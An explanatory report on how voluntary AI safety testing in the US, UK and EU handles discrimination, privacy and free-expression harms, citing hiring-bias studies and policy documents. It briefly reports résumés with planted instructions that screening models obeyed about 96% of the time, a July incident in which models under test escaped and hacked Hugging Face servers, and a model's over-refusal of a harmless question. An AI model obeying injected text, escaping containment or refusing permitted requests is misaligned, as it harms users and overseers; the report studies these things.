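# Human rights, privacy and discrimination in voluntary safety testing of AI models

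## What rights harms are and how AI models are tested

Voluntary safety testing is testing of an AI model that its developer does, or lets someone else do, by choice or agreement rather than because a law requires it. Most of it examines whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into computer networks, and whether people could lose control of it. A rights harm is a harm to an interest that human rights or civil rights law protects, such as privacy, equal treatment or free expression. Tests for large-scale dangers like weapons or loss of control are poor evidence about rights harms.

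Claude Sonnet 4 is an example. It is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to read and write it, and the company Anthropic released it in May 2025. Anthropic chooses the safeguards for each new model after testing it for dangerous capabilities, chiefly in weapons, autonomous action and hacking. Sonnet 4 went out with "level 2" safeguards, lighter than the level 3 that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the later Claude Haiku 4.5. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and their results.)

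Within weeks of the release, Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had Sonnet 4 and several other models, some dating from 2024, act as recruiters. They gave the models résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender, along with an instruction not to discriminate. The models treated the groups almost alike. The researchers then added details a real employer might include: a company name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the largest gap in interview rates across all models and settings was 12 percentage points. Where gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

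A weapons test could not have detected this. The system card for the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists Anthropic's conclusions on release under autonomy, cyber risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic tests for bias separately. The Haiku 4.5 card has a section on bias, with paired political prompts and a set of questions about stereotypes. Neither test involves choosing whom to interview, and the results do not determine the level of safeguards.

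The case does not prove that today's models discriminate by name. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant effect of names on the scores or ranks that two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, gave to job applicants. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias in the four models it tested. The researchers know this only because they ran hiring tests.

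### Models, systems and the parts of a test

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones are released. The label is also a weak guide to where rights harms arise. Anthropic described Haiku 4.5 as "not a frontier model", but it is small and fast, which gives an employer with thousands of job applications good reason to use it. Ul Haq and colleagues point out that delay and cost become critical when a business calls a model repeatedly.

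A model is the trained network, while a system is the product built on it, including its instructions, filters, tools and users. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and limits its survey to models, partly because testing a system requires knowledge of its setting that the model's developer often lacks. Roy and colleagues planted instructions to the screening software inside résumés. With weak controls, the models complied about 96% of the time, but when the prompt clearly separated the résumé from the employer's rules, the same models did so less than 6% of the time. Testing a model alone can therefore miss a harm that the product creates, as with Sonnet 4 and the careers page, or count a harm that the product would have stopped.

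An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's behaviour. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks and measures that makes evaluations comparable between models. Both have inputs, outputs, a rule for scoring the outputs, and a point of comparison for interpreting the score.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a test in which all of these are easy to see. The inputs were about 6,000 real American job postings and, for each model, 24,024 pairs of invented candidates. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. The output was a single word, yes or no, on whether to advance the candidate to a phone call. The score was the share of yes answers for each group, and the comparison was the gap between the two shares. Pairs that drew the same answer twice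 cancel out, so the gap in percentage points reduces to

100 × (b − c) / N

where b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and N the number of pairs. For GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, b was 511 and c was 895, which gives −1.6: a small but statistically solid advantage for Black names. For GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, the counts were 871 and 904, a gap of −0.14 that chance could easily produce. The only model with a significant gap in favour of White names was GPT-3.5-turbo, and that result, from a 2023 model, is now history.

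The comparison also has to allow for noise, since many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Gao and colleagues used settings that suppress this randomness. Ul Haq and colleagues could not do so with the reasoning models they tested, so they scored the same unaltered CVs seven times. In an average run, GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlist of five left out 18% of the candidates who belonged on it, and GPT-6 Luna's left out 30%. Adding a name or a demographic label to a CV produced changes of about the same size, or smaller ones in Sol's case. Someone who ran the test once and saw a candidate drop out after a change of name could have mistaken noise for discrimination. This much noise can also hide a small real bias.

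### The rights and whom they bind

Four legal terms recur in this field, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

| Term | Main source | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) and the two international covenants of 1966 that turned it into treaty law | States |
| Civil rights | National laws on equal treatment, such as the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 | Governments, and also many private employers and businesses |
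| Civil liberties | Constitutional limits on government, such as the First Amendment in the United States | Governments |
| Fundamental rights | The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, binding since 2009 | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |

Of these, civil rights law applies to companies most directly. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues recount, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells AI screening software to employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Civil liberties protect people against the government, so a company's chatbot that declines to discuss a lawful subject does not breach the First Amendment, though a government order behind the refusal might. The EU's fundamental rights apply to companies mostly through ordinary legislation such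 as data protection law, although the EU's Court of Justice has also let a job applicant rely on the Charter's ban on discrimination in a case against a private employer.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June of that year, set out how human rights apply to companies. States must protect people against abuse by businesses. Businesses should respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to them and dealing with any harm in which they are involved. People who suffer harm should have access to a remedy. The principles create no new obligations in international law, but they set an expectation for every business everywhere, over and above national law. They also affect when tests should happen, because companies should assess their effects on rights before major decisions such as a product launch.

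How much a company should do about a harm depends on its part in it. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (United Nations, 2012) distinguishes between causing a harm, contributing to it, and being linked to it only through a business partner. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop and help to put it right. A company with only a link should use its influence over the partner but need not provide the remedy itself. If an employer builds a screening tool on a developer's model and the tool discriminates, the employer has caused the harm. It is arguable whether the developer has contributed to the harm or is only linked to it, and the answer may depend on what the developer knew or could have found out by testing. Under the guide, respecting rights in one area cannot offset a failure in another, so good results on weapons tests would not make up for a privacy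 leak.

### How severe a harm is

A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. The Guiding Principles set out three measures of severity, and practitioners commonly consider likelihood as well.

- Scale is the gravity of the harm. A model that gives a woman's address to a violent former partner does graver harm than one that gives away her taste in films.
- Scope is the number of people affected. A biased screening tool harms more people in the hands of a thousand employers than in the hands of one.
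- Remediability is the possibility of restoring people to where they were before. An employer can reconsider a rejected application, but nobody can make a published medical record secret again.
- Likelihood is the chance that the harm will happen. An error in one conversation out of 10,000 sounds rare, but at a million conversations a day it happens a hundred times daily.

A harm can count as severe on any one of the first three factors. The UN's 2012 guide mentions probability but ranks it below severity, so a low probability alone does not justify giving a severe harm lower priority. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) follows the consultancy BSR in treating likelihood as a factor alongside the others in its framework for evaluating models.

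Tests of one model at a time assess scope less well than the other measures. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave the same hiring choices to ten openly available models from ten developers, testing each model before and after the further training that makes it useful. The share of applicants rejected by all the models was 5.6% before that training and 17.3% after it. After training, the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's combination of race, gender and age. Much of the agreement probably reflected skills and degrees, which is what an employer would want. The inequality between groups came mainly from a shared bias against older applicants. Applying elsewhere does little to help an applicant rejected by a biased employer if the next employer's model has the same bias.

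### Four kinds of harm

Privacy loss takes several forms. A model may reproduce passages of its training data, which is called memorisation, and these may contain someone's telephone number or medical history. It may pass on what a user told it in confidence. It can also infer what a person never stated. Karvonen and Marks removed names from résumés and added college affiliations. The models still treated candidates differently when the college was historically Black, so the obvious privacy measure of deleting names had not removed the information about race.

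Discrimination divides into allocative harm, the unequal distribution of something of value such as a job or a loan, and representational harm, a demeaning or stereotyped portrayal of a group. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They gave GPT-4o-mini a male and a female version of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills. In their worked example, "Emily Walker" became "Ryan Allen". On average the model estimated a salary $899 higher for the male version, an allocative difference. It also described the female version in warmer words and with fewer words for drive and competence, a representational difference. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the figures are historical. The researchers also changed pronouns and descriptive phrases, so the results don't isolate the effect of the name. The difference in the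 model's adjectives largely followed the phrases they had inserted.

The third kind of harm is limits on expression and access to information. A model may refuse lawful and harmless requests (over-refusal), present one side of a political question more fully than the other, or leave out facts that the public needs. Claude Haiku 3.5, a 2024 model, refused to tell parents the common warning signs of radicalisation, but its successor, Haiku 4.5, answered the question.

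In the fourth kind of harm, a user wrongs someone with the model's help. The user may want to track a former partner, run a romance scam or make sexual material about a child, and the victim may never have used the system. Developers already test for some of this. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports an updated set of tests on tracking and surveillance. This kind of harm is closest to conventional safety testing, since both concern help to someone with bad intentions. Preventing it can conflict with preventing the third kind, because a model that refuses every question about hidden tracking devices will also refuse someone trying to find one in her own car.

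### What makes a test voluntary

Some bias testing is compulsory. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated tools that employers use in hiring decisions. This duty applies to a system, meaning a tool in a particular use. Voluntary testing mostly examines the underlying general model, before anyone knows all the ways customers will use it. Such testing takes three forms.

The most common kind of testing is first-party evaluation, in which the developer tests its own model. In third-party evaluation, someone independent of the developer does the testing. Several developers have written down which dangers they test for and what they will do about the results. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) name Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and argue that such company risk taxonomies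 shape public ideas of which risks matter.

Governments also test models by agreement with the developer, who may provide access before release. In one system card, Anthropic lists "red teaming" with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as part of its work on biological risk. Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a model misbehave. Reuel and colleagues surveyed evaluations of bias, privacy and other social effects, but left out cooperative tests like those of Britain's AI Security Institute because those tests dealt with other subjects, such as biosecurity.

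The remaining form is a code that companies sign, such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signing is voluntary, but companies that decline must still comply with the AI Act, the EU law whose duties the code helps signatories to meet.

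## What government testing covers in the United States and Britain

In 2023 the British and American governments both wanted safety testing of AI models to check for bias. By late 2026 the testing institutes of both countries had turned to security, and the newest American programme was based on a document the White House would not publish. British ministers announced the change and told Parliament where work on bias would go instead. In the United States the subject disappeared with less publicity, as a new administration replaced its predecessor's orders and agreements with its own.

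### Britain's institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to "the most extreme risks of all". *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, published by The Independent in February 2025, quotes Sunak and reports that Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had just renamed the body the AI Security Institute. Kyle insisted that its work "won't change", but the department said it would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech". According to The Independent, the remit had previously included AI's wider effects on society as well as crime, security and the risk of AI acting autonomously.

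Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". He said the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...". In a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote more bluntly that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

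The word "always" is hard to reconcile with Sunak's launch, when he named bias as one end of the range that the institute would study. The two are consistent on a narrow reading, because Kyle's statement to Parliament denied only that bias was the centre of the institute's work, not that it was part of the remit. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with AI and society, told The Independent that the government had earlier committed itself to tackling harms such as bias through the institute, and that it was unclear whether it still had a plan to address them anywhere else.

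Kyle named two other places for the work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance covers the checks that give a buyer or a regulator grounds to trust an AI product. Both could do some good, but Kyle described neither as a programme for testing frontier models before release. The institute has the partnerships with developers that Kyle credited with making "scientifically informed tests" of new models possible. By the ministers' own account, then, work on bias went to parts of the department that do not do early testing.

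The government took discrimination and limits on expression out of the institute's focus but kept part of the fourth kind of rights harm, the abuse of people with a model's help. Kyle gave the institute a new criminal misuse team, to work with the Home Office, and listed fraud and child sexual abuse among the crimes of concern. Both are rights harms of this fourth kind, even if the government classes them as security matters. Kyle did not mention privacy in either the statement or the letter, which left its position unstated.

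### The American promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to President Biden's White House, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The commitments are more specific about rights than any later agreement between the American government and developers that has been made public.

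Under the first commitment, companies would have their own staff and outsiders red-team their models, and would give "significant attention" to dangers including biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the use of tools, self-replication and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The sixth commitment was to publish a report on every significant new model, including a discussion of the model's effects on fairness and bias. The seventh was to prioritize research on avoiding bias and discrimination and on protecting privacy.

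The companies promised to test for bias, report on it and study it, but for privacy they promised only research. A company could have kept every commitment without checking whether its model gave out people's telephone numbers. The commitments do not mention freedom of expression.

The promises that referred to particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They would often have excluded a cheap model that an employer might use to sort job applications. The Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) pointed out that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

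Biden's executive order 14110 of October 2023 came at the high point of official interest in rights harms, but its call for testing leaned towards security. Its principle on safety, as published on GovInfo, the government's document site, called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations of AI systems" before use. It named biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and other dangers to national security as the most pressing risks. Civil rights and privacy had separate sections, which were largely instructions to federal agencies about guidance, enforcement and their own use of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct in its entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

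### From safety institute to CAISI

The American counterpart of Sunak's institute was the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department replaced it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told the new centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks to national security, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI now houses NIST's AI evaluations and its partnerships for assessing frontier models, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities*.

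CAISI's predecessor signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so the agreements now covered most of the leading American developers. According to NIST's official announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release, and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Staff from across the government may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. The new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the parties renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's directives and *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration's policy paper of July 2025. In the plan, the administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity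 and inclusion from its general guidance on AI risk.

NIST described the risks only as "national security-related capabilities and risks". It did not name any weapon or type of attack, or mention bias, privacy or civil rights. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* also describes evaluations of each model's national-security risks and capabilities. Anthropic's arrangement, at least, includes biological risk. The agreements may cover more than the short press release mentions, but the release shows what the government chose to announce as their purpose. CAISI has also measured political censorship in Chinese models, which bears on free expression, but NIST announced no similar testing for the American models.

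Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure the most the model could do for an attacker. This makes sense for testing weapons and hacking risks, but it would work badly for many rights harms, which depend on the instructions and filters in the finished product.

### The order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, defines the AI models it covers by their hacking ability. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text in the Federal Register, directs officials to build a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides whether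 a model qualifies and must consult several other officials.

The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Through it a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help the government to choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

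An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days of access, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The signed order contains nothing on bias, privacy or civil rights. The closest it comes is directing the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or take data unlawfully, which protects personal information from theft but does nothing to detect whether a model has memorised it.

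Because the threshold rests on hacking ability, a model that many employers use could still fall below it.

The order expressly rules out reading it as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance, but the arrangement may not be voluntary in practice. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau sent Anthropic a directive that took two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off the market worldwide within ninety minutes. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. These dates come from the *Complaint* (2026) that opened a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that works on threats to American democracy. A developer who has watched this happen to a competitor may find it hard to decline a voluntary review. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "'voluntary'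 in name only". Senator Mark Warner has proposed a bill that would replace voluntary access with a compulsory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August 2026 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. The official would not describe it, saying that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone". The next day, companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic came to Washington to go through the text, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini's sources called it the current draft, so it was still unclear whether the document was final. Some smaller companies also attended, although *Left-right coalition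 seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally left small and open-source developers out of its discussions.

Officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying that the document is still changing, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". This distinction is sound because developers or foreign governments that knew the exact hacking tasks could prepare a model to do well or badly on them. Publishing a list of the kinds of risk under review would give away much less.

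Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, made a similar case in a letter to Trump on 9 September with 27 other organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They asked the government to disclose the framework's standards, requirements and structure, but accepted that it might need to withhold some portions. They argued that the public should be able to oversee a process that could restrict its access to powerful models, and that rules known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. They did not request tests for discrimination or privacy, although the signatories included the National Fair Housing Alliance and Restore The Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance. People outside the process would first need the disclosure the groups requested before they could argue about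 what the framework omits.

Protect Democracy had gone to court eight days earlier. In August, it had asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a related government clearinghouse for software flaws. It said it did not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. In July, models under test at OpenAI had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy argues in its complaint that independent evaluators studying that failure could not know whether the government's review tests for it. Researchers who study discrimination likewise cannot tell whether their work duplicates the government's or fills a gap.

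The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and was withholding all of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), a small news site's account of the government's letter and index, gives the little that is known about the text. It is seven pages long, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July 2026. Another 28 records are messages to AI companies about which trusted partners may have early access to a covered model, and the last is a draft of the June order.

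The government claimed three exemptions from disclosure for the framework itself. One protects information properly classified for national security, which seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August about unclassified things. The government may have classified all or part of the text later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of the claims.

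The order that led to the framework concerns cyber capabilities, but the framework's seven pages may also cover dangers other than hacking. The public has not been told which models it covers, which companies take part, what the tests measure, or whether it addresses bias, privacy or expression. Its scope may also be changing. The Daily Signal reported in August that the administration was considering extending it to open models, whose weights anyone can download.

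### The accord of September 2026

The White House made its next agreement with developers in public. On 29 September, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred term for AI in general.

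*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

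Mascellino lists the risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in ways nobody intended. The last of these reflects incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed in the summer. Neither Mascellino nor Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports any mention of discrimination, privacy or free expression. By contrast, the promises that four of the same companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) made in 2023 listed bias alongside biological weapons as a subject for red-teaming.

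The newer accord calls for more oversight than the 2023 commitments, which included neither a board committee nor an internal team to review the work of those doing the checks. An auditor brought in under the accord could in principle examine hiring or privacy tests if a company included them among its controls. But the accord names no auditors and has no legal force, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes. Trump called it "morally binding". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball observed that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices how companies handle consumers' data.

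The 2023 commitments may still apply. The companies said they intended to keep to them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and Duball describes Congress as still at an impasse. By those terms, the companies that signed in 2023 should still be red-teaming their most powerful new models for bias and reporting on fairness. The accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which gives them a way to add subjects, but so far they have not announced that they will add rights harms.

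The table sets out the risks that each programme's sponsors have named in public.

| Programme | Date | Risks named | Rights harms included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | Launched 2023 | From bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks | Yes: bias |
| US company commitments | July 2023 | Weapons, hacking, tool use, self-replication, bias and discrimination | Bias in tests and reports; privacy in research only |
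| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023; revoked January 2025 | In its principle on safety: biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, other national-security dangers | Yes, but in sections separate from that principle |
| UK AI Security Institute | Renamed February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse, risks from the models themselves | Some abuse of individuals; no focus on bias or free speech; privacy not mentioned |
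| CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 5 May 2026 | National-security risks, in general terms | None named |
| US Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | No |
| Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models | 31 July 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| White House accord (Joint Commitment) | 29 September 2026 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, unintended hacking | None reported |

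## Fundamental rights in the European Union's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act counts harm to fundamental rights among the "systemic risks" that developers of powerful AI models must assess and reduce. Developers can show that they do this by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts finished in July 2025. Under the code, a developer must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with large cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of control. The developer may set aside discrimination or loss of privacy without testing for either.

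The duties on systemic risk apply to the most capable general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 3(65) of the Act, which the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes, sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.
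- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that others build on it.

The Act also has recitals, explanatory passages that guide its interpretation but create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists "harmful bias and discrimination" and harm to privacy among the risks that international approaches have identified. It also describes systemic risks as growing with a model's capabilities and reach. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces the list to the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. Caroli helped write the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

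### From the third draft to the final text

Discrimination was on the code's compulsory list until the third draft, according to Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues. In that draft, which the Commission published on 11 March 2025, the drafters cut the list to the four dangers above and moved non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration". A developer had to take up one of these risks only if it could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

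The change also affected decisions about release. For each compulsory risk, a developer had to define measurable levels and name at least one that it would consider unacceptable. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), a critique by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, likens these levels to red lines. A developer would have had to set an unacceptable level for hacking ability, but not for discrimination.

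The drafters said that some of the risks they had left off the list were serious. They explained that they made the change because they wanted the list to cover risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and because they thought other laws, or other parts of the AI Act, dealt better with the rest. Critics also suspected commercial pressure. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter to the Commission, quotes an explanation that the drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on what many companies already did. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act also sent a protest.

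The final text, published on 10 July 2025, dropped the division into "selected" and "other" risks, and every signatory must now include rights in its search for risks. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, an assessment by a Dutch group that took part in the drafting, welcomes a code that "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary". But the four compulsory risks of the third draft remain as "specified" risks, and CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also reads the final text as requiring an assessment of those four in every case.

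### What a signatory must do about a rights risk

The procedure is in Measure 2.1 and Appendix 1 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. A signatory first lists the potentially systemic risks that could come from its model. It works from five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on examples that include privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression.

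It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk on the list. The three conditions in the Act's definition are "essential characteristics". Others, such as being hard to reverse or increasing with the model's reach, are only contributing characteristics. Possible sources of risk include "discriminatory bias" and the number of people and businesses using the model. Where the appendix is unclear, signatories should interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm, which the European Commission's *Article 3* uses to define "risk".

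Finally, the signatory decides which of the listed risks are systemic. This procedure does not apply to the four specified risks, which automatically count as systemic. Most of the later steps for a rights risk depend on whether the signatory decides it is systemic.

| Stage | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Discrimination, privacy loss, limits on expression |
|---|---|---|
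| Identification | Always systemic | The signatory decides |
| Scenarios and model tests | Required | Required only if the signatory finds the risk systemic |
| Deciding what is acceptable | Measurable levels based on capabilities | If systemic: the same, or other criteria where levels do not suit the risk |
| Independent outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | If systemic: required, with the same exceptions |
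| Report to the Commission's AI Office | How the signatory identified and tested the risk, and the results | How it searched for rights risks; tests and results only if systemic |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a major cyber breach, 10 for a death | Within 15 days for a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights |

A signatory does not have to use outside evaluators if its model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches for qualified evaluators and finds none.

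The code requires signatories to test models only for risks they have already identified as systemic. To decide whether discrimination is a systemic risk, a company can rely on published research, incident reports and what it knows of similar models. It must describe this process to the AI Office, but the public may never see the reasoning, because signatories need to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, a limit that CSET criticises.

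A company that follows the code can still break the law. CSET says that signing brings a "presumption of conformity", but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Samwald and Bengio each chaired a drafting group. If a signatory wrongly dismissed a systemic risk to rights, the Commission could still enforce the Act against it.

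### A model that scores loan applicants unequally

Suppose a developer is about to release a frontier model that would recommend approving 80% of loan applicants with German names, but only 74% of otherwise identical applicants with Turkish names. Suppose also that nobody has yet run the paired test that would reveal this difference.

The developer puts discrimination on its list, since non-discrimination is among the code's examples. Many banks could adopt the model, so the conditions of market impact and spread at scale look easy to meet. It is less clear whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, because the developer can argue that a much smaller model might treat the two groups just as unequally. If the developer accepts that argument, the code does not require it to run the paired test, bring in an outside evaluator or decide how large a gap it would tolerate.

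The developer could also reach the opposite conclusion. Banks might hand over whole decisions to the new model only because it can read years of statements, tax records and letters, which earlier models handled badly. Unequal lending on a large scale would then depend on the model's advanced capabilities. The developer would have to write scenarios, run state-of-the-art tests, set its own criteria for an acceptable gap, and fix the model or withhold it if the gap was too wide. ALLAI objects to developers setting their own criteria for any systemic risk, because this leaves commercial companies to decide what society should tolerate.

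The duty to report incidents applies in both cases. EU law already forbids ethnic discrimination in services such as lending, so the developer would have to report a breach within 15 days of learning that its model played a part. It might never find out, because a rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, and a gap of six points shows up only in the records of many applicants, which the bank holds.

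### The argument from high-impact capabilities

The drafters defended their reading of the Act when they published the final text. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, they said "the core component" of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. They wanted the Commission to declare that the duties cover only risks specific to the most advanced models.

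CDT argued in its response to the third draft that this creates a second hurdle. A model must first be powerful enough to count as one with systemic risk, and then each risk must come from what makes the model powerful. CDT argues that a widely used model can multiply an existing harm without any new capability, and that Recital 110 mentions reach alongside capabilities for this reason. It also points to parts of the Act that assume models can endanger rights. Developers must report infringements of rights as serious incidents, and the Commission may write its own rules if technical standards neglect fundamental rights.

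The drafters have the stronger argument about the wording of Article 3(65). Reach can explain why a risk has a significant impact, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. However, the recital makes it hard to exclude risks to rights as a category, because lawmakers are unlikely to have listed bias and privacy if neither could ever qualify as a systemic risk. The code's final text requires each risk to be judged separately, which fits the Act better than the third draft's approach.

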